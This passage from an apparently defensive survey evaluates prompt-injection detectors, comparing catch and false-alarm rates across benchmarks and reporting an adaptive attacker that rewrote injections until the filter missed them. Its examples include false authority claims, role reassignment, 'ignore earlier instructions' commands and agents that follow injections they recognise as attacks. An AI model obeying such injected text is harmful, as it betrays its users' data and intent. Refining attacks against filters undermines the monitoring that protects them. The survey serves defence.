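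The assumption that attempts are independent is doubtful here too. A text classifier normally gives identical text the same score, so resending a blocked email achieves nothing. But an attacker who learns from each failure can do better than the formula predicts, because later attempts are more likely to succeed. The attacker may not even need to practise on the target, since anyone can download Prompt Guard 2 and test wording against it privately.

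An attacker can send one email to many people. If the email has a 0.1 percent chance of working on each of 100,000 recipients, the expected number of victims is 100, whether or not the outcomes are independent. But if the outcomes are correlated, the actual number can be far from 100. When all the recipients use the same assistant with the same detector, an email that gets through once may well get through almost everywhere.

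Repeated attempts also give the defender more chances to notice an attack. If the detector has a 90 percent chance of flagging each attempt, independently of the others, the chance that it misses five in a row is 1 in 100,000. David C recommends monitoring partly because attackers will probably need to refine an attack, so failed tool calls could reveal it early. This helps only if someone recognises the relevant flags, which is unlikely if they are among 10,000 false alarms that day. Grouping flags by sender, or by the address to which the assistant was about to send data, would make a series of attempts easier to find.

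### Two layers of defence

The model resists many attacks by itself, so a developer might estimate how many attacks succeed by multiplying the detector's failure rate by the model's. If the detector misses 10 percent of attacks and the model obeys 2 percent of the malicious instructions it reads, the estimate is 0.2 percent, or two attacks in 1,000.

Multiplying the detector's miss rate by the rate at which the model obeys injected instructions gives the attack success rate only if the two failures are independent. For example, out of 1,000 attacks, a detector might miss 100 and the model might obey 20 if they reached it. If those 20 are spread evenly, two are among the 100 missed, so two succeed. If the detector misses all 20, they all succeed, and if it catches all 20, none do. The two error rates alone are therefore consistent with any success rate from 0 to 2 percent.

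In the contest with the simulated mail assistant, emails that evaded detection were less likely to make the model call its sending tool, which favoured the defenders. The opposite may be true in other cases. If the model resists attacks because it has seen similar ones in training, as Ye and colleagues suspect, and the detector learned from the same published attacks, a new kind of attack could defeat both. An attacker can also make a main model and a judge model fail together by addressing one text to both, as in an example that Willison reproduced in *You can’t solve AI security problems with more AI* (2022). A developer who wants the combined rate has to measure it on the whole system, using attacks aimed at all of it.

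### Why a text filter can't be complete

Better training can reduce a detector's error rates, but some errors would remain even with unlimited training data. The same text can be legitimate in one situation and an attack in another, and a filter that receives only the text has to classify it the same way in both.

Suppose an email asks for a copy of a signed contract. It might come from the supplier's accountant and reach a user who has told the assistant to handle suppliers' requests, but an impostor could send exactly the same words. If impostors send 1 percent of the emails with this wording, a filter that passes them all misses every one of those attacks, and a filter that flags them all is wrong 99 percent of the time. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing who sent the email and what the user wants, and neither is in the text.

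Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, develop this into a broader argument, which they call informal. They draw on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy in which a flow of information is appropriate if it fits the norms of its setting. Those norms depend on the sender, the receiver, the person the information is about, the kind of information, and the conditions for sharing it. An attacker can lie about any of these, for example by claiming that a department head has approved a refund. A rule that rejects all such claims will also block refunds that really were approved. An agent that gets all five right must still judge whether the action serves the user, and an attacker can invent reasons why it does.

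Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian built 4,200 pairs of business emails to test existing classifiers. The emails in each pair differed in one clause, which either claimed some prior authority for the assistant to act or was neutral. Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2 were close to chance at telling the versions apart, with AUROCs of 0.43 and 0.59. Meta trained Prompt Guard 2 to flag explicit attempts to override instructions, and the emails contain none, so its low score shows a gap in what it covers rather than a failure at the task it was built for.

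The false claims also made little difference to how often the model replied. When the user had asked only for a summary, Llama 3.3 70B sent a reply to 54 percent of the emails with a claim of authority and 50 percent of those without. When the user had permitted replies, it sent one in at least 97 percent of cases. The model's main failure was often replying without the user's permission, whatever the email said. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence that invented authority is an effective attack, but the argument about identical texts doesn't depend on the attack being effective.

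OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from attacks on ChatGPT. It argues that the most effective attacks now resemble social engineering, which manipulates people through plausible stories. A filter between the agent and the outside world therefore has to detect lies, often without the context it needs.

A checker that receives the user's request and knows who sent the email can avoid some of these errors. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's argument still applies if the checker can't verify what it receives, but not if verification is possible, for example because the assistant can look up the refund in the company's approval system or ask the department head. Their argument is therefore about the limits of detecting attacks by judging plausibility, and it doesn't establish how many attacks fall outside those limits.

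*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) constructs language models for which no computationally efficient filter can distinguish prompts designed to cause harmful behaviour from harmless ones. This rules out a general guarantee that efficient filters can protect every model, but it doesn't show that the models in commercial products have this limitation.

### The comparison with SQL injection

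SQL injection has a complete fix, the parameterised query, which sends the command and the visitor's input to the database separately. The fix doesn't involve recognising attacks, so it has no detection rate and no false positives, such as rejecting a customer whose name looks like a database command.

Willison recalls that websites in the 2000s tried to stop an attack related to prompt injection by deleting anything in a comment that looked like HTML, the code used to write web pages. Forums that did this couldn't host discussions of HTML. A prompt injection filter causes the same problem for someone who wants to translate an article about prompt injection.

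David C doubts that language models will ever have an equivalent of the parameterised query, and he considers comparing prompt injection to SQL injection dangerous. He prefers the analogy of a "confused deputy", an older term for a privileged program that is tricked into acting for someone without those privileges. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable" and concludes that they may be a poor choice for a system whose security can't tolerate the remaining risk.

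Even if researchers found a way to separate instructions from data inside a model, prompt injection would still differ from SQL injection, because people want an assistant to act on what it reads, while a database never needs to act on a customer's name. A user may ask an assistant to follow the payment instructions in an invoice, or to issue a refund once an approval arrives. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian point out that a defence that blocks all influence from outside text would also make the agent ignore genuine approvals. Strict separation could work well for summaries and translations, where outside text never needs to determine an action, but less well for the open-ended work that companies want agents to do.

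According to David C, SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, more than a decade after the first descriptions, because many websites depended on databases without protecting them. He expects a similar wave of breaches if developers put language models into most applications without designing for prompt injection.

### Whether 99 percent is enough

Willison has argued since 2022 that a defence that works 99 percent of the time is no good in security, because attackers will look for the remaining 1 percent. Willison (2025) cites parameterised queries, which prevent SQL injection, to answer the common objection that no security measure is perfect. Developers can make mistakes in applying them, but correcting a mistake restores full protection. If defences against SQL injection were only 99 percent effective, he wrote, nothing that relies on a database would be safe.

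The Economist made the opposing case in an article recommending the approach of Victorian engineers, who built in extra strength because they couldn't trust the quality of their iron. Willison (2025), in a post on *How to stop AI's "lethal trifecta"*, agreed that software built on language models generally calls for tolerances and redundancy, but disagreed about security. His objection is closely related to whether failures are independent. Flaws in iron occur regardless of the load, so a second beam will usually hold if the first one breaks, but an attacker looks for a place where both defenses are weak.

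People who defend imperfect filters usually claim only that the filters reduce risk. David C recommends techniques that make injection harder, along with limits on what the system can do. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, much like scams on the web, is unlikely ever to be fully solved (Fortune, 2025). According to The Decoder, OpenAI still expected that repeatedly finding attacks and quickly countering them would reduce the real-world risk over time.

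A filter deters an attacker if it lowers the expected return on an attempt, which is the chance of success multiplied by the value of success, below the attempt's cost. Suppose a stolen file is worth $1,000 and a filter lowers the success rate from 20 percent to 0.2 percent. The expected return falls from $200 to $2 per attempt. An attacker who has to spend $50 on each attempt, perhaps to place text on a reputable website, would give up. One who sends emails for a fraction of a cent each would carry on, and would need 500 emails on average to succeed if attempts were independent.

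Willison's view therefore holds where attempts take little effort, failures have no consequences for the attacker, and a single success does serious damage. An assistant that reads email from strangers, has access to confidential files and can send messages meets all these conditions. It also has what Willison calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. He recommends removing one of the three from such systems.

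The reply is stronger where each successful attack causes a small loss that the company can reverse. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds, whose employer knows that some customers will lie and limits how much the worker can give away. If an agent can lose at most $50 per case, a filter that stops 99 percent of fraudulent requests reduces the expected loss by 99 percent, provided that fraudsters don't respond with many more attempts. Willison conceded in 2022 that stopping 95 percent of attacks may be good enough for some applications.

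A filter's value also depends on what it replaces. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code for Pro, Max, and Team plans*, Willison (2026) discussed a setting that lets software decide whether a coding agent's actions may run, instead of asking the user each time. In a test that Anthropic published, people refused 13.6 percent of clearly dangerous commands, while auto mode would have blocked 89 percent. Willison accepted that auto mode was better than constant requests for approval, but noted that it would have let 11 percent of the dangerous commands through.

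Anthropic also reported that none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against its newest models in auto mode. If the attempts were independent and representative, that result would be consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with a true success rate of up to about 0.4 percent. At that rate, an attacker who made 500 attempts would have a nearly 90 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The true rate could be far lower, but the 720 attempts covered only 72 scenarios, so they provide less information than 720 unrelated attacks would. Willison wanted more independent confirmation and said he was still inclined to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

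## Catch rates on fixed collections of attacks

Most published detection rates come from fixed collections of text, such as Shire and Kim's PIDS-Bench. A researcher gathers attacks and harmless texts, labels each one, and counts how many of each kind a detector flags. Anyone can repeat such a test and compare detectors on the same texts. But the score depends heavily on how closely the test resembles the detector's training data.

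### Training and testing on the same datasets

Researchers usually pool several public datasets, train a detector on most of the texts and test it on the rest. In five-fold cross-validation, a common version, they divide the pool into five parts and train the detector five times, each time testing it on the part they left out. The detector never trains on the exact texts in the test, but it trains on others from the same datasets.

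When a test takes its harmless emails and its attacks from different datasets, a detector can score well by recognising the dataset instead of the attack. The emails in the Enron dataset are all harmless office mail, while those in llmail are all attacks from a contest involving a simulated mail assistant. A detector trained on both could learn what a contest email typically looks like without learning what makes it an attack. It would do well in the test, then miss an attack that looks like ordinary office mail.

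The problem is serious in Fomin's collection of 18 datasets and 105,000 texts. After he merged two similar datasets, 17 remained, and 11 of those contain only attacks or only harmless texts. A classifier that identified every text's dataset and gave that dataset's more common label would be right about 90 percent of the time, even if it had learned nothing about attacks. Fomin trained a classifier to identify the datasets, and it was right for 96.6 percent of texts, compared with 5.6 percent for guessing.

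### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Fomin's alternative is to train the detector on every dataset except one, test it on the one left out, and repeat this for each dataset. The detector then can't raise its score by recognising a dataset, because it has never trained on text from the one used to test it.

Fomin's main detector was an activation probe on Llama-3.1-8B. It had an AUROC of 0.996 in cross-validation. When Fomin held out whole datasets, the AUROC fell to 0.912, meaning that a random harmless text got a higher score than a random attack 8.8 percent of the time, up from 0.4 percent.

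The fall was very uneven. Six datasets come with an official test set, which allowed Fomin to compare the two methods on each.

| Dataset | Correct when the probe trained on the same dataset | Correct when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Mosscap (attempts to extract a password) | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav (mixed attacks and harmless prompts) | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire (mixed) | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron (harmless office emails) | 99.2% | 82.6% |
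| SafeGuard (mixed) | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset (mixed) | 80.2% | 77.7% |

The two columns use different samples from each dataset, so the gaps are approximate. The Enron row matters most for a mail assistant. All the Enron emails are harmless, so every flag is a false positive. The probe flagged 0.8 percent of them when it had trained on similar mail and 17.4 percent when it hadn't. It flagged only 0.4 percent of the prompts in Dolly, another harmless dataset that Fomin left out of training in the same way, so a company that relied on the Dolly figure would greatly underestimate the false positive rate on its mail.

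Fomin repeated the comparison with three other language models, and AUC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points. The catch rate on some datasets also depended heavily on the model. The probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9 percent of the attacks in InjecAgent, a collection of injections hidden in tool results, while a probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none of them.

Leaving out one dataset usually left similar ones in the training data, so the test mostly didn't require the detector to recognise an entirely new type of attack. But the similar datasets didn't always help. When Fomin left out all three datasets of indirect injections together, accuracy on them was less than one point lower than when he left them out one at a time, so training on two of them had done very little to help the probe recognise the third. For harmful requests, by contrast, leaving out both datasets together lowered accuracy by 26.5 points.

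### Dataset shortcuts

To examine what a classifier had learned, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that converts a language model's hidden state into a much longer list of numbers, most of which are zero. Each number is called a feature, and ideally it tracks one concept that a person can recognise, such as role-play. He trained a classifier on these features, which gave each feature j a weight wⱼ, and then retrained it with each dataset left out in turn. A feature's retention is

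rⱼ = minᵢ ( wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ )

where wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is the feature's weight after training without dataset i. If the retention is close to 1, the classifier relied on the feature about as much whichever dataset was missing. Fomin calls a feature a dataset shortcut if its retention is below 0.5, which means that removing a single dataset more than halves the feature's weight. One feature kept only 3 percent of its weight without the Jayavibhav dataset, even though it was much more active on attacks than on harmless text. A developer who checked only how often it was active would have thought it a good sign of an attack.

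By this definition, 28 percent of the 50 most heavily weighted features were shortcuts for Llama-3.1-8B, and 44 percent for Gemma-3-27B. These shares depend a lot on the cutoff. For Llama, the share is 14 percent with a cutoff of 0.3 and 56 percent with 0.7.

These features may not explain the fall in AUC, because removing all of them changed the average AUC on the mixed datasets by only 0.1 points. Fomin suggests that other features compensate for the missing ones, and he doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. He also tried seven standard fixes, none of which improved overall accuracy by more than 0.7 points. One of them removed the 16 directions in the hidden state that best identified the dataset. Accuracy rose by 21 points on llmail but fell by 34 points on InjecAgent, and the overall result was slightly worse. Some of the information that identifies a dataset therefore seems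 to help identify attacks too, so a developer can't simply delete it. A more practical response is to test a detector on the application's own traffic, using texts from a source that wasn't used to train it.

### Ready-made detectors on the same texts

Fomin ran several ready-made detectors on his collection, along with a judge model that used four different prompts.

| Detector | Indirect injections caught | Harmless texts flagged |
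|---|---|---|
| Protect AI's classifier | 8.0% | 4.2% |
| Deepset's classifier | over 99.9% | 82.4% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 37.3% | 0.4% |
| Judge model, basic prompt | 11.0% | 1.4% |
| Judge model, prompt that names indirect injection | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| Judge model, prompt with three examples | 46.0% | 3.5% |
| Judge model in the role of a security analyst | 93.0% | 18.9% |

The judge model's results come from a smaller sample of about 10,000 texts, so they are best compared with each other. Deepset's classifier, which uses the same DeBERTa design as Protect AI's, caught 99.8 percent of all attacks, but it would also block four out of five harmless texts. Protect AI's classifier missed more than nine in ten indirect injections.

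The four judge prompts all ran on Llama-3.1-8B, so the difference between catching 11 and 93 percent of attacks is entirely due to the wording. The prompt that caught 93 percent also flagged 91.1 percent of the harmless emails in one of the datasets, which would make it useless in a mail assistant. Llama-3.1-8B is a small model from 2024, and a stronger judge might depend less on its prompt. Still, a catch rate reported for "a judge model" means little without the prompt.

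Even a perfect score in this comparison can be misleading. Protect AI's classifier and Prompt Guard 2 both caught every password extraction attempt. Those samples all contain the same system prompt, and Protect AI warns that its classifier produces false positives on system prompts. The classifiers may have reacted to the system prompt instead of the attack. Testing them on the same system prompt with a harmless question would settle this, but Fomin reports no such test.

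The false positive rates in the table differ too much for the detection rates to be compared directly, so Fomin also adjusted his probe's threshold to match the false positive rates of some rivals, though not those of Protect AI's or Deepset's classifier. At a false positive rate of 3.0 percent, the probe caught 60.4 percent of indirect injections, while Meta's Llama Guard, a classifier for harmful content, caught 27.4 percent. At 0.4 percent, the probe caught only 20.5 percent, well below Prompt Guard 2's 37.3 percent. This contradicts the claim in the paper's summary that the probes lead on indirect attacks at matched false positive rates. The result at 0.4 percent matters more for a service that receives few attacks, because at 3 percent false alarms would far outnumber real detections. Prompt Guard 2 may have had an advantage, though, because its training data included published collections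 of attacks, which may overlap with the test data. Fomin could exclude test datasets only from his own probe's training.

### Detection at low false positive rates

Akinrele and Gowda compared detectors at equal false positive rates as well as on overall measures such as AUC. They trained several detectors on 694 prompts from three public datasets and tested them on four sets of texts. The first came from the same sources as the training data. The second combined harmful requests with ordinary instructions, and the third combined injections with harmless prompts from NotInject, which contain words typical of attacks. The fourth was the Qualifire dataset, with 1,993 attacks and 1,993 harmless prompts. They also tested Protect AI's classifier without retraining it. The table gives the share of attacks each detector caught at a 5 percent false positive rate.

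| Detector | Same sources as training | Harmful requests | Injections and harmless look-alikes | Qualifire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa classifier | 94% | 52% | 60% | 29% |
| RoBERTa classifier | 96% | 58% | 35% | 31% |
| Word frequencies only | 62% | 28% | 54% | 15% |
| Protect AI's classifier | 27% | 21% | 0.3% | 33% |

Protect AI's classifier was the best of the four on Qualifire but caught almost nothing in the set with look-alikes. A buyer who saw only one of those results would misjudge how it handles the other kind of traffic. The simple detector based on word frequencies beat RoBERTa on the set with look-alikes. Akinrele and Gowda attribute this to distinctive wording in that set's attacks, so the detector may have benefited from the kind of shortcut Fomin describes. When they gave it extra signals for typical attack phrases, its detection rate there dropped from 54 to 5 percent,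 presumably because the harmless prompts contain such phrases too.

At a false positive rate of 1 percent, the results were much worse. DeBERTa and RoBERTa each caught about 10 percent of the attacks in Qualifire, although RoBERTa's AUC there was 0.84. One combined detector had an AUC of 0.91 on texts from the same sources as its training data, yet it caught no attacks at a false positive rate of 1 percent. AUC averages over every possible threshold, including many that no developer would use, so a detector can have a high AUC and still catch no attacks at the few thresholds that would be practical.

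These numbers have wide margins of error. The first test set contains only 40 harmless prompts, so a 1 percent false positive rate there means no false alarms at all. Akinrele and Gowda trained each of their own detectors three times on different samples, and DeBERTa's 60 percent on the look-alikes is an average with a standard deviation of 37 points. They also measured each detection rate at the threshold that produced 5 percent false positives on the test set itself, but a real developer has to choose the threshold in advance. In Fomin's experiments, the best threshold ranged from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another, so a threshold chosen on one kind of text may be far from the best one for another.

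### Web pages from real websites

The attacks in these collections come mainly from researchers and contests. Perplexity, which offers a web browser with a built-in agent, has published two collections of web pages for testing detectors. The first, BrowseSafe, has 14,719 pages, with attacks created for the test. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends it to 38,675 pairs of pages, including 32,187 with injections that Perplexity's agent encountered on live websites between September 2025 and September 2026.

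Each pair consists of a page with an injection and a copy without it. Both have the same topic, layout and source, so a detector can't use the most obvious shortcut, which is recognising where a page came from. To protect privacy, a language model rewrote the text around each injection but left the injection unchanged. A detector trained on these pages might therefore learn a different shortcut, which is noticing the change in style.

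The selection of pages also affects the scores. Chen and colleagues started with about 1.1 million different pages that either Perplexity's own classifier or a set of search patterns had flagged. The collection leaves out any injection that both missed, so detection rates on it are probably higher than on all the injections the agent encountered. Three language models then voted on whether each page really contained an injection, and only 5.3 percent passed. Even if all of those came from the roughly 600,000 pages that Perplexity's classifier flagged, only about one in ten of its flags would have been correct. A low share is expected when attacks are rare, although the vote may also have rejected some real attacks.

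Some agents read web pages as HTML. Others read them as Markdown, a simplified text version, or as the accessibility tree, a description of the page's elements that browsers provide for screen readers. Chen and colleagues tested detectors on the same 18,350 pages in all three formats. In the table below, BrowseSafe-Guard is Perplexity's 0.8-billion-parameter classifier, and the others are general models with a detection prompt. Each cell gives the detection rate, derived from the published scores, followed by the false positive rate.

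| Detector | HTML | Markdown | Accessibility tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98% / 1.4% | 94% / 7.4% | 92% / 5.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97% / 14.3% | 97% / 15.1% | 96% / 13.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% / 21.0% | 97% / 21.2% | 97% / 19.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80% / 4.0% | 77% / 3.8% | 77% / 4.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% / 1.4% | 16% / 6.5% | 14% / 4.7% |

The strongest general models catch nearly all the attacks, but they flag far too many harmless pages to be used for automatic blocking. BrowseSafe-Guard does much better and costs about $0.18 per thousand pages, compared with at least $18.95 for the frontier models. However, Chen and colleagues trained it on 29,500 pairs from the same collection, and the general models had no such training. Its scores therefore come from the standard test, and Fomin's experiments suggest they could fall considerably on pages from another source.

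When its false positive rate is held at around 1 percent, BrowseSafe-Guard catches about 97 percent of attacks in HTML and 83 percent in the other two formats, although every version of the page contains the full injection. Detection rates in Markdown are 14 to 16 points lower for some types of attack, including those that assign the agent a new role, but only 4 points lower for explicit commands to ignore earlier instructions.

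The same model can catch different attacks in different formats. GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, caught 74 percent of attacks in its best format and 88 percent when a flag in any of the three formats counted as a detection. A developer could use all three, but the false alarms would also add up. GPT-5.4 nano caught about 25 percent of attacks in screenshots, which some agents use instead of text, compared with 90 percent in the accessibility tree. Its false positive rate was also lower on screenshots, at 7 percent compared with 39 percent, so part of the difference is that it flagged screenshots less often whether or not they contained an attack. A version of BrowseSafe-Guard for screenshots did slightly better than the text version on Markdown.

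The collection covers more than 70 languages, but Chen and colleagues' published scores combine all the languages and all twelve types of website. About 89 percent of the injections contain some English. In 24 percent of the pairs, the injection and the page share no language, usually because the injection is in English and the page is not. A detector could use that mismatch as a clue, so a good overall score is weak evidence that it would catch a Russian injection on a Russian page.

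The dates in the collection show how quickly a fixed test can become outdated. Chen and colleagues had found 481 combinations of attack type, position on the page and goal by the end of 2025, and 614 by September 2026. The share of injections that assign the agent a new role rose from 21 to 35 percent between the last quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026. Every injection from a live website has a date, so a developer could train a detector on the older ones and test it on the newer ones, which would be closer to what happens in production.

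Chen and colleagues also gave fifteen of the general models a task to carry out on each attacked page, and counted even partial steps towards the attacker's goal as following the injection. In 74 percent of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had recognised it as an attack in the separate detection test. Claude Opus 5.5 both recognised and followed the injection on 16 percent of pages, and GPT-6 Astra on 1.6 percent. These results are a good argument for running detection as a separate step, since a model can follow an injection that it would recognise if asked to check for one. They also mean that a model's detection score is a poor guide to its safety as an agent.

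### Revising the attacks after each failure

A fixed test can measure how many known attacks a detector catches, and it allows a fair comparison of detectors at the same false positive rate. It can't measure how well a detector resists someone who changes an attack after it fails. To estimate this, Chen and colleagues added an adaptive attacker, built from language models that read the agent's response after each failed attempt and rewrote the injection. The attacker had up to 64 attempts at each of 1,024 tasks, in a sandbox with invented data.

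Against seven agents without a separate detector, the original injections succeeded on 0.5 to 4 percent of tasks. The revised injections succeeded on 31 percent of tasks against Claude Sonnet 5, 65 percent against GPT-5.5, and 79 to 95 percent against the other five. Many of these successful attacks only changed the agent's answer. For goals that required changing something in the sandbox, such as a file or a message, the rate against Claude Sonnet 5 was 8 percent.

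Chen and colleagues then repeated the attacks on one agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, with BrowseSafe-Guard checking each page first and blocking those it flagged.

| | Without the detector | With the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded on the first attempt | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| Succeeded within 8 attempts | 78.9% | 60.4% |
| Succeeded within 64 attempts | 93.6% | 84.2% |
| Ordinary tasks completed when there was no attack | 97.9% | 91.2% |

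BrowseSafe-Guard blocked 94.5 percent of the pages with the original injections, but the attacker eventually succeeded on 84 percent of tasks. In almost all of those cases, the final version of the page had passed the detector. The detector raised the attacker's average number of attempts from 10 to 17, counting each unsuccessful search as 64 attempts. It also blocked 6.9 percent of clean pages, so the agent completed fewer of its ordinary tasks.

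This attacker had advantages that a stranger planting text on a website would usually lack, including a detailed account of each failure and the chance to start over after every attempt. Someone who could practise on their own copy of the agent would have similar advantages. The 94.5 percent detection rate was accurate for the original attacks, but it did not measure how easily an attacker could find versions that the detector would miss.

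## False alarms on harmless text and what they cost

Some detectors flag harmless text because it contains a word that is common in attacks, such as "ignore". They may flag a software manual that tells readers to ignore whitespace, or a programmer's question about whether to ignore a warning. Flagging harmless text because it resembles an attack is over-blocking, which papers usually call over-defense.

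Shire and Kim could see the cause of false alarms in the simplest detector they trained for PIDS-Bench, which adds up a weight for each word or pair of words. "Tool", "internal", "disregard" and "system" had some of the largest weights towards classifying text as an attack. The detector gave a score of 0.85 to a request for help writing a system prompt that would resist attacks, and 0.72 to a question about why a phrase used in attacks is risky. At the usual threshold of 0.5, it would block both, although people who send such messages are usually trying to prevent prompt injection.

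### PIDS-Bench

PIDS-Bench measures over-blocking alongside missed attacks. Its main collection contains 35,000 English texts, slightly more than half of them attacks, which Shire and Kim split into parts for training, choosing thresholds and testing. Five further sets each test for a particular weakness:

- 1,472 harmless prompts about security, system prompts or the behaviour of AI models
- 405 attacks with disguised characters, such as digits in place of letters
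- 2,297 texts in which six types of attack appear in more equal numbers
- 2,000 texts from medicine, law, finance and programming, half of them attacks
- 1,998 texts in unusual formats, such as JSON, a data format that software tools often return

The benchmark covers seven detectors. Shire and Kim trained three, one based on word frequencies and two based on the small language models DistilBERT and DeBERTa. The other four were ready-made: Protect AI's classifier, another injection classifier called DeBERTa-PI, Prompt Guard 2, and the smallest version of Llama Guard 3. Each detector kept the same threshold for every set, as it would in an application where the kind of incoming text can't be known in advance.

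Many papers summarise such tests with F1, which combines precision (the share of flags that are real attacks) with the detection rate:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

F1 is 1 for a perfect detector and falls towards 0 if either precision or recall does. The score depends on the mix of texts in the test. Most of the harmless texts in the main PIDS-Bench test are ordinary requests, so a detector can get a high F1 there while often flagging some other kinds of harmless text as attacks.

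The table below shows each detector's F1 on the main test and the share of harmless look-alikes it flagged at its default threshold. Shire and Kim selected 872 of these look-alikes by topic from three public collections of chats and instructions, and wrote the other 600 to resemble attacks more closely.

| Detector | F1 on the main test | Public look-alikes flagged | Specially written look-alikes flagged |
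|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.988 | 31.4% | 48.1% |
| DistilBERT | 0.983 | 46.1% | 48.4% |
| Word frequencies | 0.966 | 46.2% | 33.2% |
| Protect AI's classifier | 0.904 | 8.3% | 41.0% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 0.804 | 82.5% | 77.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 (smallest version) | 0.569 | 23.7% | 9.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.539 | 10.2% | 22.3% |

DeBERTa flagged about 23 of the 1,848 harmless texts in the main test, or 1.2 percent. It flagged about 274 of the 872 public look-alikes, which are harmless texts that resemble attacks, or 31 percent. Mislabelled attacks can't explain the higher rate, because a second person checked 200 of the look-alikes without seeing the original labels and agreed on whether the text was harmless in 199 cases.

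However, part of the gap may come from the training data. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini had paraphrased every harmless text in Shire and Kim's training data, while most of the public look-alikes are messages that people typed to chatbots. DeBERTa flagged 37 percent of those messages but only 5 percent of the look-alikes from Dolly, a collection whose other texts had appeared in the training data as paraphrases. DeBERTa may have learned to associate real users' writing with attacks, much as Fomin's classifiers learned to recognise datasets. Protect AI's classifier, which was trained on different data, flagged far fewer of the public look-alikes.

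Whether a text is harmless can also depend on who wrote it. Some of the public look-alikes tell the chatbot to play a role or run a command. DeBERTa flagged 59 percent of the prompts worded this way and 25 percent of the rest. Such an instruction is normal from a user, but a developer who scans invoices would probably want to know if a stranger's email contained one. Some of these false positives therefore matter less for a detector that checks only outside documents.

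### Trying every threshold

Raising a detector's threshold reduces false alarms, but may not reduce them enough. Shire and Kim tried every threshold from 0 to 1 on the three detectors they had trained, and none kept F1 at 0.95 or higher while flagging at most 10 percent of the public look-alikes. Among the thresholds that met the F1 requirement, the lowest average false positive rates were 23 percent for DeBERTa, 24 percent for the word-frequency detector and 28 percent for DistilBERT.

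When the detectors wrongly flag harmless text, they usually give it a very high score. In one training run, DeBERTa gave 63 percent of the harmless texts that resemble attacks a score of 0.1 or less, and 32 percent a score of 0.9 or more. A threshold high enough to avoid flagging the second group would also miss many attacks. Adjusting the scores to better estimate probability doesn't help either, because it leaves the texts ranked in the same order.

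This result depends on the F1 requirement. Even with no false alarms, a detector needs a detection rate of about 90 percent to reach an F1 of 0.95. A developer who accepted a lower detection rate would have more choice. DistilBERT could use a threshold that keeps its false positive rate on the whole set of look-alikes to 5 percent, but it would then catch 79 percent of the attacks in the main test. Shire and Kim had to use the look-alikes' labels to find that threshold, and a real developer wouldn't have those labels.

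The result also provides little evidence about detectors trained on other data. Protect AI's classifier flagged fewer than 10 percent of the public look-alikes at its default threshold, but its F1 was too low. When Shire and Kim chose a threshold to maximise F1, the classifier's F1 reached 0.93, but it flagged more of the look-alikes.

### Formats, subjects and length

The format of a text can make over-blocking worse. When Shire and Kim reformatted harmless look-alikes, DeBERTa flagged 72 percent of those put into JSON, 80 percent of those surrounded with other text, and 92 percent of those given an opening like that of a system prompt. These rates would be lower for ordinary text, but the JSON result is relevant to agents, whose tools often return JSON.

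Subject matter had a less consistent effect. DistilBERT and the word-frequency detector each flagged about 25 percent of harmless legal texts but almost no medical ones, although DistilBERT's legal rate varied widely between training runs. On programming texts, DistilBERT flagged only 3 percent of harmless texts but caught only 44 percent of attacks. The trained detectors did well on the remaining two sets. They caught 97 to 99 percent of the disguised attacks, though they had trained on the same kinds of disguise. The two language models caught at least 96 percent of each type of attack.

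Long documents are another source of false alarms. *PIShield* (2025), which presents a detector based on a language model's internal states, tested several detectors on two collections of long harmless texts and found extremely high false positive rates for three earlier ones, DataSentinel, AttentionTracker and TaskTracker. A developer who has tested a detector only on short prompts therefore can't assume it will work on contracts or reports.

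### Extra training on harmless look-alikes

If a detector has learned to associate certain words with attacks, a natural remedy is to train it on harmless texts that contain those words. Shire and Kim added 419 harmless texts written to resemble attacks to the training data, none of which appeared in the tests, and retrained DeBERTa and DistilBERT.

| | DeBERTa before | DeBERTa after | DistilBERT before | DistilBERT after |
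|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specially written look-alikes flagged | 48.1% | 0.1% | 48.4% | 1.2% |
| Public look-alikes flagged | 31.4% | 31.0% | 46.1% | 39.0% |

The extra training almost eliminated false alarms on the specially written texts but made no difference to DeBERTa on the public texts. DistilBERT may have improved slightly on the public texts, but the change was small compared with the variation between training runs. Results showed no clear trend across 100, 200, 300 and 419 extra examples, so more examples of the same kind would probably not have helped.

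A developer who tested only on specially written look-alikes would conclude that the problem was solved. The detectors seem to have learned what those texts look like without learning the difference between discussing an attack and carrying one out. Shire and Kim didn't try training on look-alikes from public sources, which might work better. A company with a deployed application could do the equivalent by collecting its own false alarms, checking that they are harmless, and adding them to the training data.

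### NotInject and content-safety models

Li and Liu (2024) introduced an earlier test of over-blocking, NotInject, in *InjecGuard*. They looked for words that were much more common in attacks than in harmless text, and had a language model and three people with security expertise remove irrelevant ones. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 339 harmless sentences, each containing one to three of the remaining words, and the researchers checked the sentences by hand. Li and Liu also ran the detectors on ordinary harmless text and on attacks.

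| Detector | NotInject sentences flagged | Ordinary harmless text flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard (first version) | 99.1% | 73.2% | 97.1% |
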